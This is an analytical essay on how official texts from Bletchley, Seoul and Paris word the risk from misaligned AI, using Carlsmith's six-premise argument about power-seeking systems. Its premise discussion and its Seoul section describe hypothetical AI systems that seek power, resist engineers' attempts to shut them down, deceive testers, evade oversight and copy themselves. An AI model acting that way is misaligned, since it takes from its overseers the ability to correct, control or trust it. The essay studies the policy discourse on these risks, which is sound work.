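# "Loss of control" and "catastrophic harm": how government declarations and official reports word the risk from misaligned AI

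## The full argument, and the kinds of official document that shorten it

Since 2023, governments have used a small set of phrases to describe the danger from misaligned artificial intelligence (AI). Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and adopted *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which refers to "issues of control" and to "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The summit also led to a series of expert assessments. The latest, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), lists "loss of control" among eight emerging risks.

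"Loss of control" and "catastrophic harm" abbreviate a longer argument: people may build AI systems whose goals differ from their own, some of those systems will seek power, and humanity may permanently lose power as a result. To judge how much of that argument a government has accepted, a reader needs to know the full argument and what kind of document the government put its name to.

### The six premises

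Carlsmith (2021) divided the argument into six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He gave all six a deadline of 2070 so that many of his readers could expect to live to see whether they were true, but the reasoning does not depend on the date. In plain words, the premises are as follows.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, that plan, and that understand power. Such systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real influence, such as hacking, scientific research or political strategy. They also pursue objectives by making plans, using a picture of the world accurate enough to show what gaining power over people would achieve.

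2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy these systems. Many valuable tasks, such as running a business or a research programme, seem to call for planning of this kind. Carlsmith also counts the case where nobody wants a planning system as such, but the cheapest way to automate a task produces one.

3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive to deploy. The premise compares two difficulties. It does not require that the safe version be impossible, only that the flawed one be a good deal easier to make.

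4. Some of the deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and the damage is very large. Carlsmith sets the bar at more than $1 trillion in total, about six times the cost he gives for Hurricane Katrina.

5. This power-seeking grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power. A single dominant system could bring that about, and so could many systems that compete with one another.

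6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation. This is a judgement of value more than a forecast. Someone who expected AI systems to create a good world without human direction could accept premises 1 to 5 and reject this one.

Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith gave them probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent in turn, which multiply to about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He called the numbers unstable, and when he tried low and high values for each premise, the product ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. Still, they illustrate how someone can find one premise likely and doubt the next. A government can expect companies to build powerful planning systems without agreeing that those systems will take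 power from people.

Carlsmith's premise 3 concerns whether a system behaves well in the situations it actually meets, not in every physically possible situation. Developers might therefore succeed by limiting what a system can do or where it operates. They might fail because the system passes its tests by deceiving them, because they overrate their ability to predict its behavior, or because a competitor is about to deploy first.

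Premise 4 is based on an idea called instrumental convergence. Money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any objective, so a system that plans, and that understands its situation well enough to notice this, has a reason to acquire them. Carlsmith treats this as an empirical claim about a wide range of systems, and one that may have exceptions. He gives the example of a system that manages an electricity grid. Its designers want it to supply towns A and B, but in certain storms it sends electricity only to town A. The people of town B may suffer badly, but the system does nothing to prevent engineers from repairing it. It would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted the engineers when they tried to take it off the grid.

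Premise 4 need not lead to premise 5, because people may notice the behaviour and stop it, which Carlsmith calls correction. A laboratory that sees a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut it down, whereas a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of machines is much harder to remove. Early failures in weak systems might lead to recalls, new laws or international bans, but they might also lead to superficial fixes while less cautious developers carry on. Premise 5 requires correction to fail globally and permanently, which is a much stronger claim than that some system escapes its operators.

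Carlsmith also shortened the argument himself, in an appendix to his report. That version has three premises: the systems become feasible, safe ones are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones, and the unsafe ones disempower people on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe. Its wording omits the incentives and merges the last three steps into one. He warned that using very few premises can hide how many separate things have to be true. This applies even more to an official text that covers the subject in a sentence or two.

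The six premises do not cover every worry about AI. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, call the same line of reasoning the "Problem of Power-Seeking" and review it as one of two influential arguments for catastrophic risk. A catastrophe also does not require all six premises to be true. For example, Carlsmith mentions that someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

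### Misalignment, control and frontier AI

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals that differ from what its developers or users intend. It differs from malfunction. A trading system that tries to make money for its owner but loses it through a bad forecast is incompetent but not misaligned. Carlsmith compares misalignment to an employee who steals from the company, not one who gives a poor presentation. Misalignment also differs from misuse, in which the system carries out its user's harmful intentions. The premises concern only misalignment that leads a system to seek power.

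In most official writing, "control" means people's ability to direct, correct or stop AI systems. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that writers seldom define the word, and they propose a broader meaning of control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their account, a society could lose control of its food supply because AI disrupted it, even if no AI system had gained control of anything. It could also keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling every AI system. They add that writers often assume, without showing how, that losing control of AI systems leads to losing control of the world. In Carlsmith's argument, that step depends on premise 5.

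"Loss of control" does not always involve misalignment either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases in which people deliberately release highly autonomous systems. Definitions also differ on how final the loss must be. The executive summary by Bengio and colleagues requires "no clear path to regaining control", whereas *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes a passage from the same edition that requires regaining control to be "either extremely costly or impossible".

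The Bletchley Declaration defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models of the day. The term also covers some specialised systems capable of causing harm. The standard is relative, so a model can drop out of the category merely because others have overtaken it. Premise 1, by contrast, depends on fixed properties: planning, capability at tasks that confer power, and an understanding of what power is for. A text about frontier AI may therefore concern systems that lack one or more of those properties.

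### Five kinds of document

A negotiated declaration sets out views and intentions that several governments share, but it is not a treaty. Officials draft it, and all the parties must agree to every sentence. At Bletchley those parties included China and the United States, and New Zealand joined almost a year later. The main verbs are ones such as "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage", and the text contains no penalty for a government that does nothing.

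A single government can publish a paper without the agreement of other governments. The paper sets out a ministry's or agency's assessment or plans, which a later paper can replace. It may guide the government's own staff and spending, but it does not by itself create duties for companies. Governments acting alone can also differ considerably in which risks they cover. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), the mandate of South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

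Governments may instead commission a report from outside experts, and the main example is the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members to an advisory panel, but the panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the content. The report makes no specific policy recommendations and carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. Ministers from the United Kingdom and India wrote forewords, but a government does not adopt the findings by contributing a foreword or nominating an expert.

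A code of practice sets out steps for companies to manage a risk, in enough detail that they can follow the steps and an outsider can check them. Regulators, industry and independent experts may all help draft it. Joining is typically voluntary, though a code has more force if a regulator accepts compliance with it as evidence that a company has met a legal duty. Companies also write their own safety frameworks, which are similar but looser. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and note that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some risk-management practices into legal requirements.

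A statute is a law passed by a legislature. It binds the people and companies it covers whether or not they agree with it, and a public authority can enforce it. The European Union's AI Act is one example, and the European Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose AI under it. The definition of a term in a statute can determine who has a legal duty.

The same term can mean different things in different kinds of document. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" for the effects of widespread deployment across society, such as job losses, and put loss of control under a different heading. They point out that the AI Act applies the term to general-purpose models that pose "risks of large-scale harm". A reader who applied the expert report's definition to the Act would misjudge what the law covers.

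A document's legal force is also a poor guide to how much of the argument it contains. The expert report is not binding but spends about eight pages on loss of control. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments endorsed, covers it in a few sentences.

### Checking a text against the premises

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its own claims to Carlsmith's premises in an appendix, with a note that the two sets are closely related but not identical. The same method works for a single official sentence if each premise is marked as stated, implied or omitted. A premise is "stated" if the words express it, even in different vocabulary or with a hedge such as "could". It is "implied" if the words do not express it but the sentence needs it, or something close to it, to make sense. It is "omitted" if the sentence would make just as much sense were the premise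 false.

Here is an invented sentence: "Companies face strong pressure to deploy ever more capable AI agents, and if these agents come to pursue goals that nobody intended, people could lose control of them, with catastrophic results."

| Premise | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Capable planning systems become feasible | Implied | The warning presupposes that companies can build such agents, though no word covers their understanding of power |
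| 2. Strong incentives | Stated | "Strong pressure to deploy" |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build | Omitted | The word "if" raises the possibility of misalignment but not the difficulty of avoiding it |
| 4. Some systems seek power, with great damage | Implied | Unintended goals alone do not explain why operators could not simply switch the agents off |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment of humanity | Omitted | People lose control of "them", the agents, for an unspecified time |
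| 6. Existential catastrophe | Omitted | "Catastrophic results" could describe a disaster from which humanity recovers |

The marks involve judgement, most of all for premise 4. A stricter reader might mark it as omitted, reasoning that operators can lose control of a system through bad design or a slow response even when the system isn't seeking anything. Each mark therefore needs its reasons stated beside it.

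Small changes of wording can alter the result. If the sentence ended "people could permanently lose the power to decide their own future", it would state premise 5 instead of omitting it, though only as a possibility. An author may omit a premise because they reject it, because they take it for granted, or because a partner objected to it, and a reader cannot tell which from the sentence alone.

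## The Bletchley Declaration's sentences on control and catastrophe

The governments that met at Bletchley Park discussed misaligned AI almost entirely in the fourth paragraph of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*. In the first of its six sentences, they define the frontier and state that "particular safety risks" arise there. In the second, they name two sources of danger, misuse and problems of control. The other four cover why these problems exist, which fields worry the governments most, how bad the harm could be, and why they think it is urgent to learn more. The phrase "issues of control" appears once more, in a later passage where the governments ask developers for plans to prevent such issues.

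### What each clause does

The sentence on control begins "Substantial risks may arise". A risk is already a possibility, so "may" is a second hedge, and "potential" in the next phrase, "potential intentional misuse", is a third. The paragraph's opening sentence is firmer, because there the governments write that risks "arise" at the frontier, without "may". The signatories therefore agree that frontier models bring dangers of some kind, but leave open whether misuse and control problems are yet among them. A government that thought the models of 2023 harmless in these respects could sign without contradicting itself. "Substantial" also doesn't specify how large the risks are, whereas Carlsmith's fourth premise sets a threshold of $1 trillion in damage.

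The Bletchley Declaration describes the danger as "unintended issues of control". The United Kingdom, as host, had used a blunter term before the meeting. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) states that the summit would concentrate on misuse and on "loss of control risks", a phrase that does not appear in the declaration. A loss of control means that someone had control and then did not, whereas an "issue" can be much less serious. The word covers a chatbot that ignores an instruction, a model that behaves differently once customers start using it, and a system that nobody can shut down. Signatories accepted that something in this range might happen, but the sentence does not specify where in the range.

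The phrase also leaves out who holds control, who loses it and what gains it, whereas in the full argument humanity loses power to AI systems. The reader has to decide whether the sentence concerns a developer and its own model, an operator and a product, or people in general and AI in general. The press had similar trouble with the idea. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023), a Bloomberg report on documents circulated before the summit, refers to "the ability for advanced systems to lose control", as if the AI systems were the ones losing it.

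"Unintended" narrows the phrase a little. It seems to exclude the deliberate release of a highly autonomous system, which the Singapore Consensus counts as loss of control. Under the declaration's division, such a release would presumably be misuse.

The remaining words, "relating to alignment with human intent", are the closest the governments come to describing misalignment. Without them the sentence could refer to a broken off switch. But "relating to" is weaker than "caused by", and the sentence does not specify whose intent matters, which could be the developer's, the user's or a government's. In the pre-summit paper, UK officials had written of systems "aligned with our values and intentions". The declaration omits values and replaces "our" with "human". China, the United States and Saudi Arabia would probably find it hardest to agree on values, so the shorter phrase may have been easier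 to sign, although no published record confirms that this was the reason for the change. Under the shorter phrase, a system that faithfully helps a terrorist is aligned with a human's intent, so alignment in this sense would not prevent the misuse mentioned in the same sentence.

According to the third sentence, the issues exist "in part" because people do not fully understand "those capabilities", which are therefore hard to predict. This differs from the explanation in the full argument. Carlsmith's third premise is about the difficulty of making a system safe, and developers might fail at that even if they understood exactly what the system can do. The phrase "in part" allows for this second cause without naming it.

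The governments then express special concern about "such risks" in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and where frontier AI "may amplify risks such as disinformation". Grammatically, "such risks" includes the control problems mentioned two sentences earlier, but the examples fit misuse better. The UK's pre-summit paper uses a bad actor carrying out biological or cyber attacks with AI as its standard illustration of misuse, and people were spreading disinformation long before AI could help them. Cybersecurity could also be relevant to misalignment, since hacking is one of the skills that would let a system gain power, but nothing in the sentence suggests that reading. Because "such as" leaves the list open, signatories who worry about an AI takeover can treat it as an unlisted example without those who find the idea absurd having endorsed it.

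The fifth sentence contains the phrase that most newspapers quoted, "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It is also the paragraph's firmest statement about the size of the danger, because the governments write that "there is potential" for such harm, without a "may". The word "even" is a concession to both sides. It places catastrophe at the far end of a range, so a doubtful government can treat "serious" harm as the normal case and "catastrophic" harm as unlikely. But every government that signed still agreed that these models could cause catastrophic harm, and several had not signed such a statement before.

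It is less clear what harm the signatories agreed was possible, because the declaration does not define "catastrophic". It sets no threshold in deaths, money or area, and does not specify who suffers the harm or whether they recover. An engineered pandemic would qualify, and so might a long failure of a national electricity grid.

The harm may be "either deliberate or unintentional", which repeats the pairing of misuse and control from the second sentence. On the natural reading, both adjectives apply to the whole phrase, so the signatories accept that a catastrophe could happen without anyone wanting it. But "unintentional" is a much wider category than "misaligned". If an AI system made a bad forecast and thousands of people died because of it, the harm would be unintentional, but the system would be incompetent rather than misaligned.

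Because a single sentence covers both kinds of harm, readers also cannot tell from it how much weight a signatory gives to each. A government might consider misuse by far the larger danger and the mention of accidents a formality. An article carried by OpenUK (2023), an organisation that promotes open-source technology, went as far as describing the summit's main theme as the risk of AI "wiping out humanity if it falls into the hands of bad actors", which includes extinction but leaves out misalignment.

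In this paragraph, the harm stems from "the most significant capabilities" of the models, that is, from what a system can do. The paragraph doesn't mention what a system might be trying to do. In the last sentence, the governments again stress knowledge, declaring that "deepening our understanding" of the risks and of actions to address them is "especially urgent". Across the six sentences, "potential" occurs three times, "may" twice and "could" twice.

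### The draft of 16 October

An earlier version of the declaration described the danger more plainly. Milligan and Deutsch saw a draft communiqué dated 16 October 2023, about two weeks before the summit, and quoted enough of it to compare with the final text.

| Draft of 16 October | Final text |
|---|---|
| "The most significant of these risks arise" | "Substantial risks may arise" |
| "issues of control" | "unintended issues of control" |
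| "AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "relating to alignment with human intent" |
| "not fully understood" | "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict" |
| "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| narrow AI with "dangerous capabilities" | narrow AI with "capabilities that cause harm" |
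| "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" | "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |
| AI "must be designed" to be safe | AI "should be designed" to be safe |
| "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |

The third row shows the important change. In the draft, AI systems "seek" influence, and human control shrinks as a result. This is a short statement of power-seeking, the behaviour at the centre of Carlsmith's fourth premise. In the final text, the editors replaced this description of what AI might do with a reference to alignment, the property whose absence might lead it to do so.

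The declaration loses the draft's point about a system seeking influence, but it gains "alignment with human intent," a term that researchers use and that connects the sentence to a body of technical work. The quoted passages of the draft don't explain why a system would seek influence, and a reader could have taken the clause for science fiction.

Most of the other changes do soften the text. The draft ranked misuse and control as the "most significant" frontier risks, and the final version does not rank the risks. The final version also adds "may" before "arise" and changes "must" to "should". The word "dangerous" appears four times in the quoted draft passages, always describing capabilities, but never in the declaration, so someone evidently removed it on purpose. "Harmful" replaced it twice, "capabilities that cause harm" once, and "significant" once. "Significant" is the most neutral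 replacement, because a cure for cancer would also be a significant capability. The drafters may then have changed "significant, even catastrophic" to "serious, even catastrophic" to avoid using "significant" twice in a sentence.

In the draft, "those capabilities" apparently referred to the "dangerous capabilities" in the previous sentence. The drafters then rewrote that sentence, so the nearest capabilities mentioned are now those "present in today's most advanced models", which makes the reference hard to follow.

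The final text is stronger in one place, where it adds that the capabilities are hard to predict. It also keeps the phrase "even catastrophic", which gave the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, what he wanted on that point. According to Milligan and Deutsch, he was pressing other countries to describe AI as capable of catastrophic harm.

A sentence about AI systems seeking influence was under consideration, and the governments adopted a text without it, so its absence is not an oversight. The comparison doesn't show who objected, or whether anyone did. A lawyer might have cut the clause because it was clumsy. Milligan and Deutsch report no government rejecting the idea. The only preference they report on this subject came from the EU, which wanted the agreed approach to match its own legislation, including attention to advanced systems and control. The UK had not dropped the idea either.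 The summit's discussion paper, as Rappler reported, described future systems that may "actively seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control", which is almost word for word the clause missing from the declaration.

No other draft seems to have reached the press. The National's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit set to highlight risk of catastrophic harm* (2023) has the same date as the Bloomberg story and quotes the same passages from the same draft, so it is not independent evidence of the wording. Both reports give only extracts, so a clause missing from them may have appeared elsewhere in the draft.

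### The timetable and the signatories

Officials aimed to settle the wording by 25 October and appear to have done so. A document registered that day under the Council of the EU's *Commission's intention to coordinate the Member States’ positions* (2023) is subtitled "Final version of the communiqué", though the Council restricted circulation of the text itself. If the subtitle is accurate, all the changes in the table happened within nine days. The UK published its discussion paper, with the clause about seeking influence, also on 25 October.

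The EU then had to approve the result. In its *Written procedure to approve the negotiations and endorse the communiqué* (2023), issued on 27 October, the Council of the EU asked member states' delegations to answer yes or no by 5 p.m. on 30 October. They could attach statements but could not amend the text through this procedure. The Council's *End of written procedure* (2023) records that every delegation voted in favour, and classes the communiqué among "non-binding instruments". The EU had therefore endorsed the text before the summit opened on 1 November, so what ministers heard at Bletchley Park is unlikely to have affected its wording.

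The list at the end of the declaration names 28 countries and the EU. France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain are listed individually, while the other EU states took part only through the Union's endorsement. The African countries on the list are Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, and the Latin American ones are Brazil and Chile. The list also includes India, Indonesia, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, and the two countries with the leading AI companies, the United States and China. Russia is not listed. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024 and accepted the existing wording.

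Because 28 governments had to accept the Declaration's wording, its hedges reflect the minimum they could all agree on. Some of them held stronger views, as the UK's own papers show.

### The paragraph and the six premises

Marking the paragraph by the method described earlier yields little. The middle column covers only the passages of the draft that the press quoted.

| Premise | Draft | Final text | Reason |
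|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capable planning systems become feasible | Implied | Omitted | A system that seeks influence has to plan and to grasp what influence is for. The final text requires high capability and nothing else |
| 2. Strong incentives | Omitted | Implied | The governments give "the acceleration of investment in technology" as a reason for urgency, which assumes that somebody expects to profit |
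| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build | Omitted | Omitted | Poorly understood capabilities are a different problem from objectives that are hard to get right |
| 4. Some systems seek power, with great damage | Stated, as a possibility | Omitted | The final text keeps the damage and drops the power-seeking |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment of humanity | Omitted | Omitted | To "reduce human control" is not to end it, and the final text has no equivalent |
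| 6. Existential catastrophe | Omitted | Omitted | "Catastrophic" also fits a disaster from which humanity recovers |

The mark for premise 4 in the final text is open to dispute. A reader who knows the summit's programme may take "issues of control" as a polite form of "loss of control", and may reason that people would lose control of a capable system only if it resisted them, in which case the premise is implied. The case for "omitted" is that the sentence makes sense without any resistance, because operators have an issue of control whenever a system does something they did not intend and cannot quickly correct.

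Specialists disagree most about premise 3, which neither version addresses. The governments treat alignment as something that can go wrong, but they don't say whether it usually will or how hard that would be to prevent. A signatory could accept the paragraph while believing that developers will solve the problem with ordinary engineering.

### What participants discussed and did not sign

The words "extinction", "existential", "takeover" and "humanity" do not appear in the declaration. On the first day of the summit, however, Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for communications and information, chaired a roundtable on loss of control over frontier AI. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) gives the main points of each roundtable, in summaries that the UK discussed with the chairs.

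Participants considered current systems fairly easy to control. The systems needed human prompting, generally failed when asked to plan over time towards a goal, and could do little by themselves in the physical or online world. Future models would probably improve in all three respects. According to the summary, current models pose no existential risk, and it is unclear whether anyone could ever build a system able to substantially escape human oversight. But there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI might pose an existential threat if it were misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled. Participants thought tighter restrictions on some parts of frontier development, and possibly even a pause, might be suitable in the near term.

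This is much closer to the full argument. The remark about planning relates to premise 1, the one about escaping oversight to premises 4 and 5, and the word "existential" to premise 6. It is also very cautious, since saying that evidence does not rule something out is weaker than saying it is likely, and the participants added that AI researchers were still debating the question.

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), issued on 2 November, reported that participants found the potential harms from misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing". This wording restored the blunter phrase "loss of control" and something like the ranking that the negotiators had removed from the draft declaration. Nobody signed the summary, and it needed no other government's consent. The UK published it as chair of the summit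 and noted that it was not a statement of British government policy.

"Existential" was also gaining a second use. The summary of another roundtable, on AI in society, describes known frontier AI as posing "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". A declaration using the word would have needed to specify what was under threat.

Journalists and politicians added references to humanity. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) said the signatories had agreed on a "potentially catastrophic risk to humanity", but the words "to humanity" were the reporter's addition. Sunak claimed that the summit's achievements would tip the balance "in favor of humanity", according to Kinnard's Associated Press report, *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* (2023). Readers who relied on such accounts would have thought that the governments had signed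 a statement about the fate of the human species.

### The complaint that the text was too weak

*The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer* (Meyer, 2023) cites a Financial Times report that several Chinese academics at the summit had signed a separate statement calling for stricter measures than the declaration contains, in response to AI's "existential risk to humanity". Meyer adds that this was not the official Chinese position. Attendees from a signatory country could therefore favour much stronger language than their government had agreed to.

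A commenter on *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was pleased with the number and importance of the countries involved, and hoped for later agreements "with teeth". This is a mild response for a discussion site where many users take extinction risk seriously and so had reason to be disappointed.

Defenders of the text mostly pointed to how much agreement there was and how little there had been before. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh directs AI:FAR, a University of Cambridge research programme on AI's future. In its *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, he read the paragraph as evidence of an international consensus that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm if developers and governments neglect safety. He was encouraged that the signatories ranged from Kenya to the United States and China. He also noted that "key aspects of AI alignment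 remain under-defined", which applies to the declaration's own use of the term. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank whose head of AI policy attended the first day of the summit, called the result "real, if high-level, progress". Ciaran Martin, a specialist in public administration who does not count himself among the "doomers", argued in the University of Oxford's *Expert comment* (2023) that the alternative to the summit "was nothing at all".

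These replies answer the charge that the declaration was worthless, but not quite the charge that it was too weak, because they leave open whether a stronger sentence was possible. The draft shows that officials had at least considered a clause about AI systems seeking influence, so a version with more of the argument in it was conceivable. Nothing in the published extracts suggests that anyone proposed the word "extinction". The roundtable summary helps explain why that would have been difficult. If participants could agree only that the evidence did not rule out an existential threat, a declaration asserting one would have gone beyond what they were prepared to claim.

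### The complaint that speculation had displaced present harms

More of the published criticism came from the opposite direction. Brent Mittelstadt, director of research at the Oxford Internet Institute, objected in the same collection of Oxford comments that the summit had defined safety "narrowly around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity, and terrorism". In his view, a decade of research on the harms of existing systems and how to deal with them was now "effectively being ignored". Lulu Shi, an Oxford lecturer in education, called the emphasis on extinction dangerous because it drew attention away from harms, such as surveillance, that already fall on marginalised groups. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, thought that agreeing AI is risky was "no progress", since everyone already knew it. She warned that the summit would have failed if it left behind only a few photographs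 and a "toothless and vague declaration".

Others objected to the approach as much as the subject. CDT's *Civil Society Communique* (2023) urged governments to treat AI safety as more than laboratory science. It called for researchers to examine systems where people use them, and to ask first whether AI was the right tool for the task. This criticism applies to the declaration's third and sixth sentences, which treat the problem as one of experts not understanding the models well enough, to be solved by understanding them better.

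A third group feared over-regulation. According to the article carried by OpenUK, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, thought the concern with existential threats was misguided. They expected it to lead to rules that would damage open-source development, in which developers publish models for anyone to use or change. About 150 people joined them in signing a statement that called open AI "an antidote, not a poison". Oliver Dowden, the host government's deputy prime minister, gave them some support, saying there should be a "very high bar" for any restriction on open source.

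Before the summit began, UK officials addressed criticism of its scope in their introduction to the event. They wrote that they did not mean to minimise misinformation, bias or the automation of jobs, but thought these were better handled through domestic policy and existing bodies such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Council of Europe. According to the chair's summary, published after the summit, participants noted that work on frontier risks is "not mutually exclusive" with work on existing harms, and many wanted both to proceed at the same time.

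The declaration's wording offers a better defence than either document. Before discussing frontier AI, the governments state that AI "also poses significant risks" in daily life, including in housing, employment and justice. They then list human rights, fairness, privacy, bias and other concerns, and call all of them "critically important". The verb here is "poses", while the frontier paragraph uses "may arise", so the text treats present harms as a fact and loss of control as a possibility.

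Several commentators noticed the change of emphasis. John Tasioulas, director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, said the governments had stretched "safety" to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". He hoped this was an admission that the talk of existential risk had been too narrow. But he also wondered whether that talk had only been a way to attract attention, or whether "safety" was just a neutral word that different factions could agree on. The Conversation's *Bletchley declaration*, which raises similar objections to the summit's theme, concludes that the worries proved "somewhat misplaced" once the text appeared. In ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval*, Rashik Parmar, chief executive of the British computing institute BCS, said he was pleased that the text included disinformation, which he considered "more pressing than speculation about existential risk".

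Still, the critics had a reasonable argument, which the list of values does not answer. The governments describe their agenda for future work as one "for addressing frontier AI risk". They acknowledge the harms of systems already in use but refer them to other forums, while they plan a research network and further summits for frontier AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh welcomed the declaration but shared part of the critics' worry, writing that attention to the frontier "must not detract" from harms that already affect vulnerable communities.

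The declaration gives less support to the fear of over-regulation. It contains no restriction on open-source models, and the governments agree that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach. Participants did debate open models at the summit. The chair's summary lists the subject among the more ambitious policies left for future sessions, noting possible safety risks as a concern and innovation and transparency as points in favor.

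## How later international declarations word the same risk

The declarations after Bletchley do not each add more of the full argument about misaligned AI, although one would expect them to if governments had grown more worried. The most detailed sentence on AI systems escaping human oversight dates from May 2024, about six months after the Bletchley Declaration, and the next summit's passage on safety contains nothing like it.

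### Two texts from Seoul

The second summit, which South Korea and the United Kingdom co-chaired in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, produced a text each day. Leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the first, which the UK government published as the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). Its nine paragraphs have no sentence on control, alignment or catastrophe. The leaders promise to address "the broad range of risks from AI" without naming any. They mention frontier AI only to recognise the "particular responsibility" of the companies that develop it and to note the safety commitments companies made at the summit.

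A day later, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). In a paragraph that goes well beyond anything agreed at Bletchley, the ministers recognise that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". They say a model might do so by getting round safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself "without explicit human approval or permission".

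In that sentence the AI system is the actor, whereas the Bletchley phrase "issues of control" has no actor. The Seoul wording also comes close to the clause that negotiators had dropped from the Bletchley draft, in which AI systems might seek "to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The ministers restored something like the second half, since a system that evades oversight reduces human control, but their paragraph does not mention influence or power, or give any reason why a system would want to escape.

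"Propensity" is also new. It means what a system tends to do, whereas the governments at Bletchley attributed the harm to capabilities, or what a system can do. A model might be able to deceive its testers without ever doing so. Carlsmith's fourth premise is about what systems do, so a text that covers only capabilities cannot express it. But the ministers mention only capabilities near the end of the statement, where they plan to define thresholds for severe risk with companies and researchers in time for the next summit.

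The ministers call the risk from evasion "severe", the same adjective they use in the preceding paragraph for the risk from models that help terrorists or other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons. They hedge both risks with "could" and "potential", so the wording does not rank evasion below weapons. However, they say that governments need more empirical data only when discussing evasion. They never define "severe", although its use for biological weapons suggests that they meant something worse than a costly malfunction.

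The ministers also acknowledge "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of highly agentic systems, which act with little human direction. They don't define "misalignment", but their wording is firmer than the Bletchley reference to issues "relating to alignment". Their one example of a safeguard is the capacity for meaningful human oversight, which is an odd choice because such a system might evade oversight.

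Of the six premises, the paragraph states the fourth as a possibility. Copying oneself without permission is a standard example of seeking power, though a stricter reader could object that evading oversight falls short of it. The paragraph also implies the first premise, since a system that deceives people and replicates has to plan. It omits incentives, the difficulty of alignment, permanent disempowerment and existential catastrophe. The ministers list behaviour that could make control hard to regain but do not discuss whether people would regain it.

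Brazil, China and Ireland signed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul ministers' statement. Mexico and New Zealand joined the Seoul statement without having signed at Bletchley. New Zealand endorsed the stronger Seoul wording five months before it joined the milder Bletchley text. The statement gives no reason for China's absence, and a country's absence does not show that its government objected to the wording.

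All ten countries in the Seoul leaders' declaration, and the EU, also appear in the Seoul ministers' statement. Within about a day, the same governments accepted one text that names no risk and another that discusses systems that deceive people and replicate. Their views on AI are very unlikely to have changed in that time, so the omission of loss of control from a declaration is weak evidence that its signatories doubt the danger.

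### Paris and New Delhi

France hosted the third summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris in February 2025. Its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* has six numbered paragraphs, one of them on safety. In that paragraph, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul meetings, note the voluntary commitments launched there, and promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity". They name no other risk. The Bletchley declaration had included disinformation as an example near the end of a list, and had also mentioned control, misalignment and severe harm, which the Paris paragraph omits.

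The paragraph's opening phrase, "Trust and Safety", fits this narrower subject, since internet companies commonly give that name to the departments that moderate content. The paragraph also omits the thresholds for severe risk that ministers had hoped to propose before the Paris summit.

Most of the statement is about other things. The copy from Canada's Prime Minister's Office (2025) lists six priorities, including narrowing digital divides, avoiding concentrated markets and making AI environmentally sustainable. "Safe" is the fifth of seven adjectives in the second priority, after "open", "inclusive", "transparent" and "ethical". The signatories also say they discussed AI and energy, for the first time at a summit.

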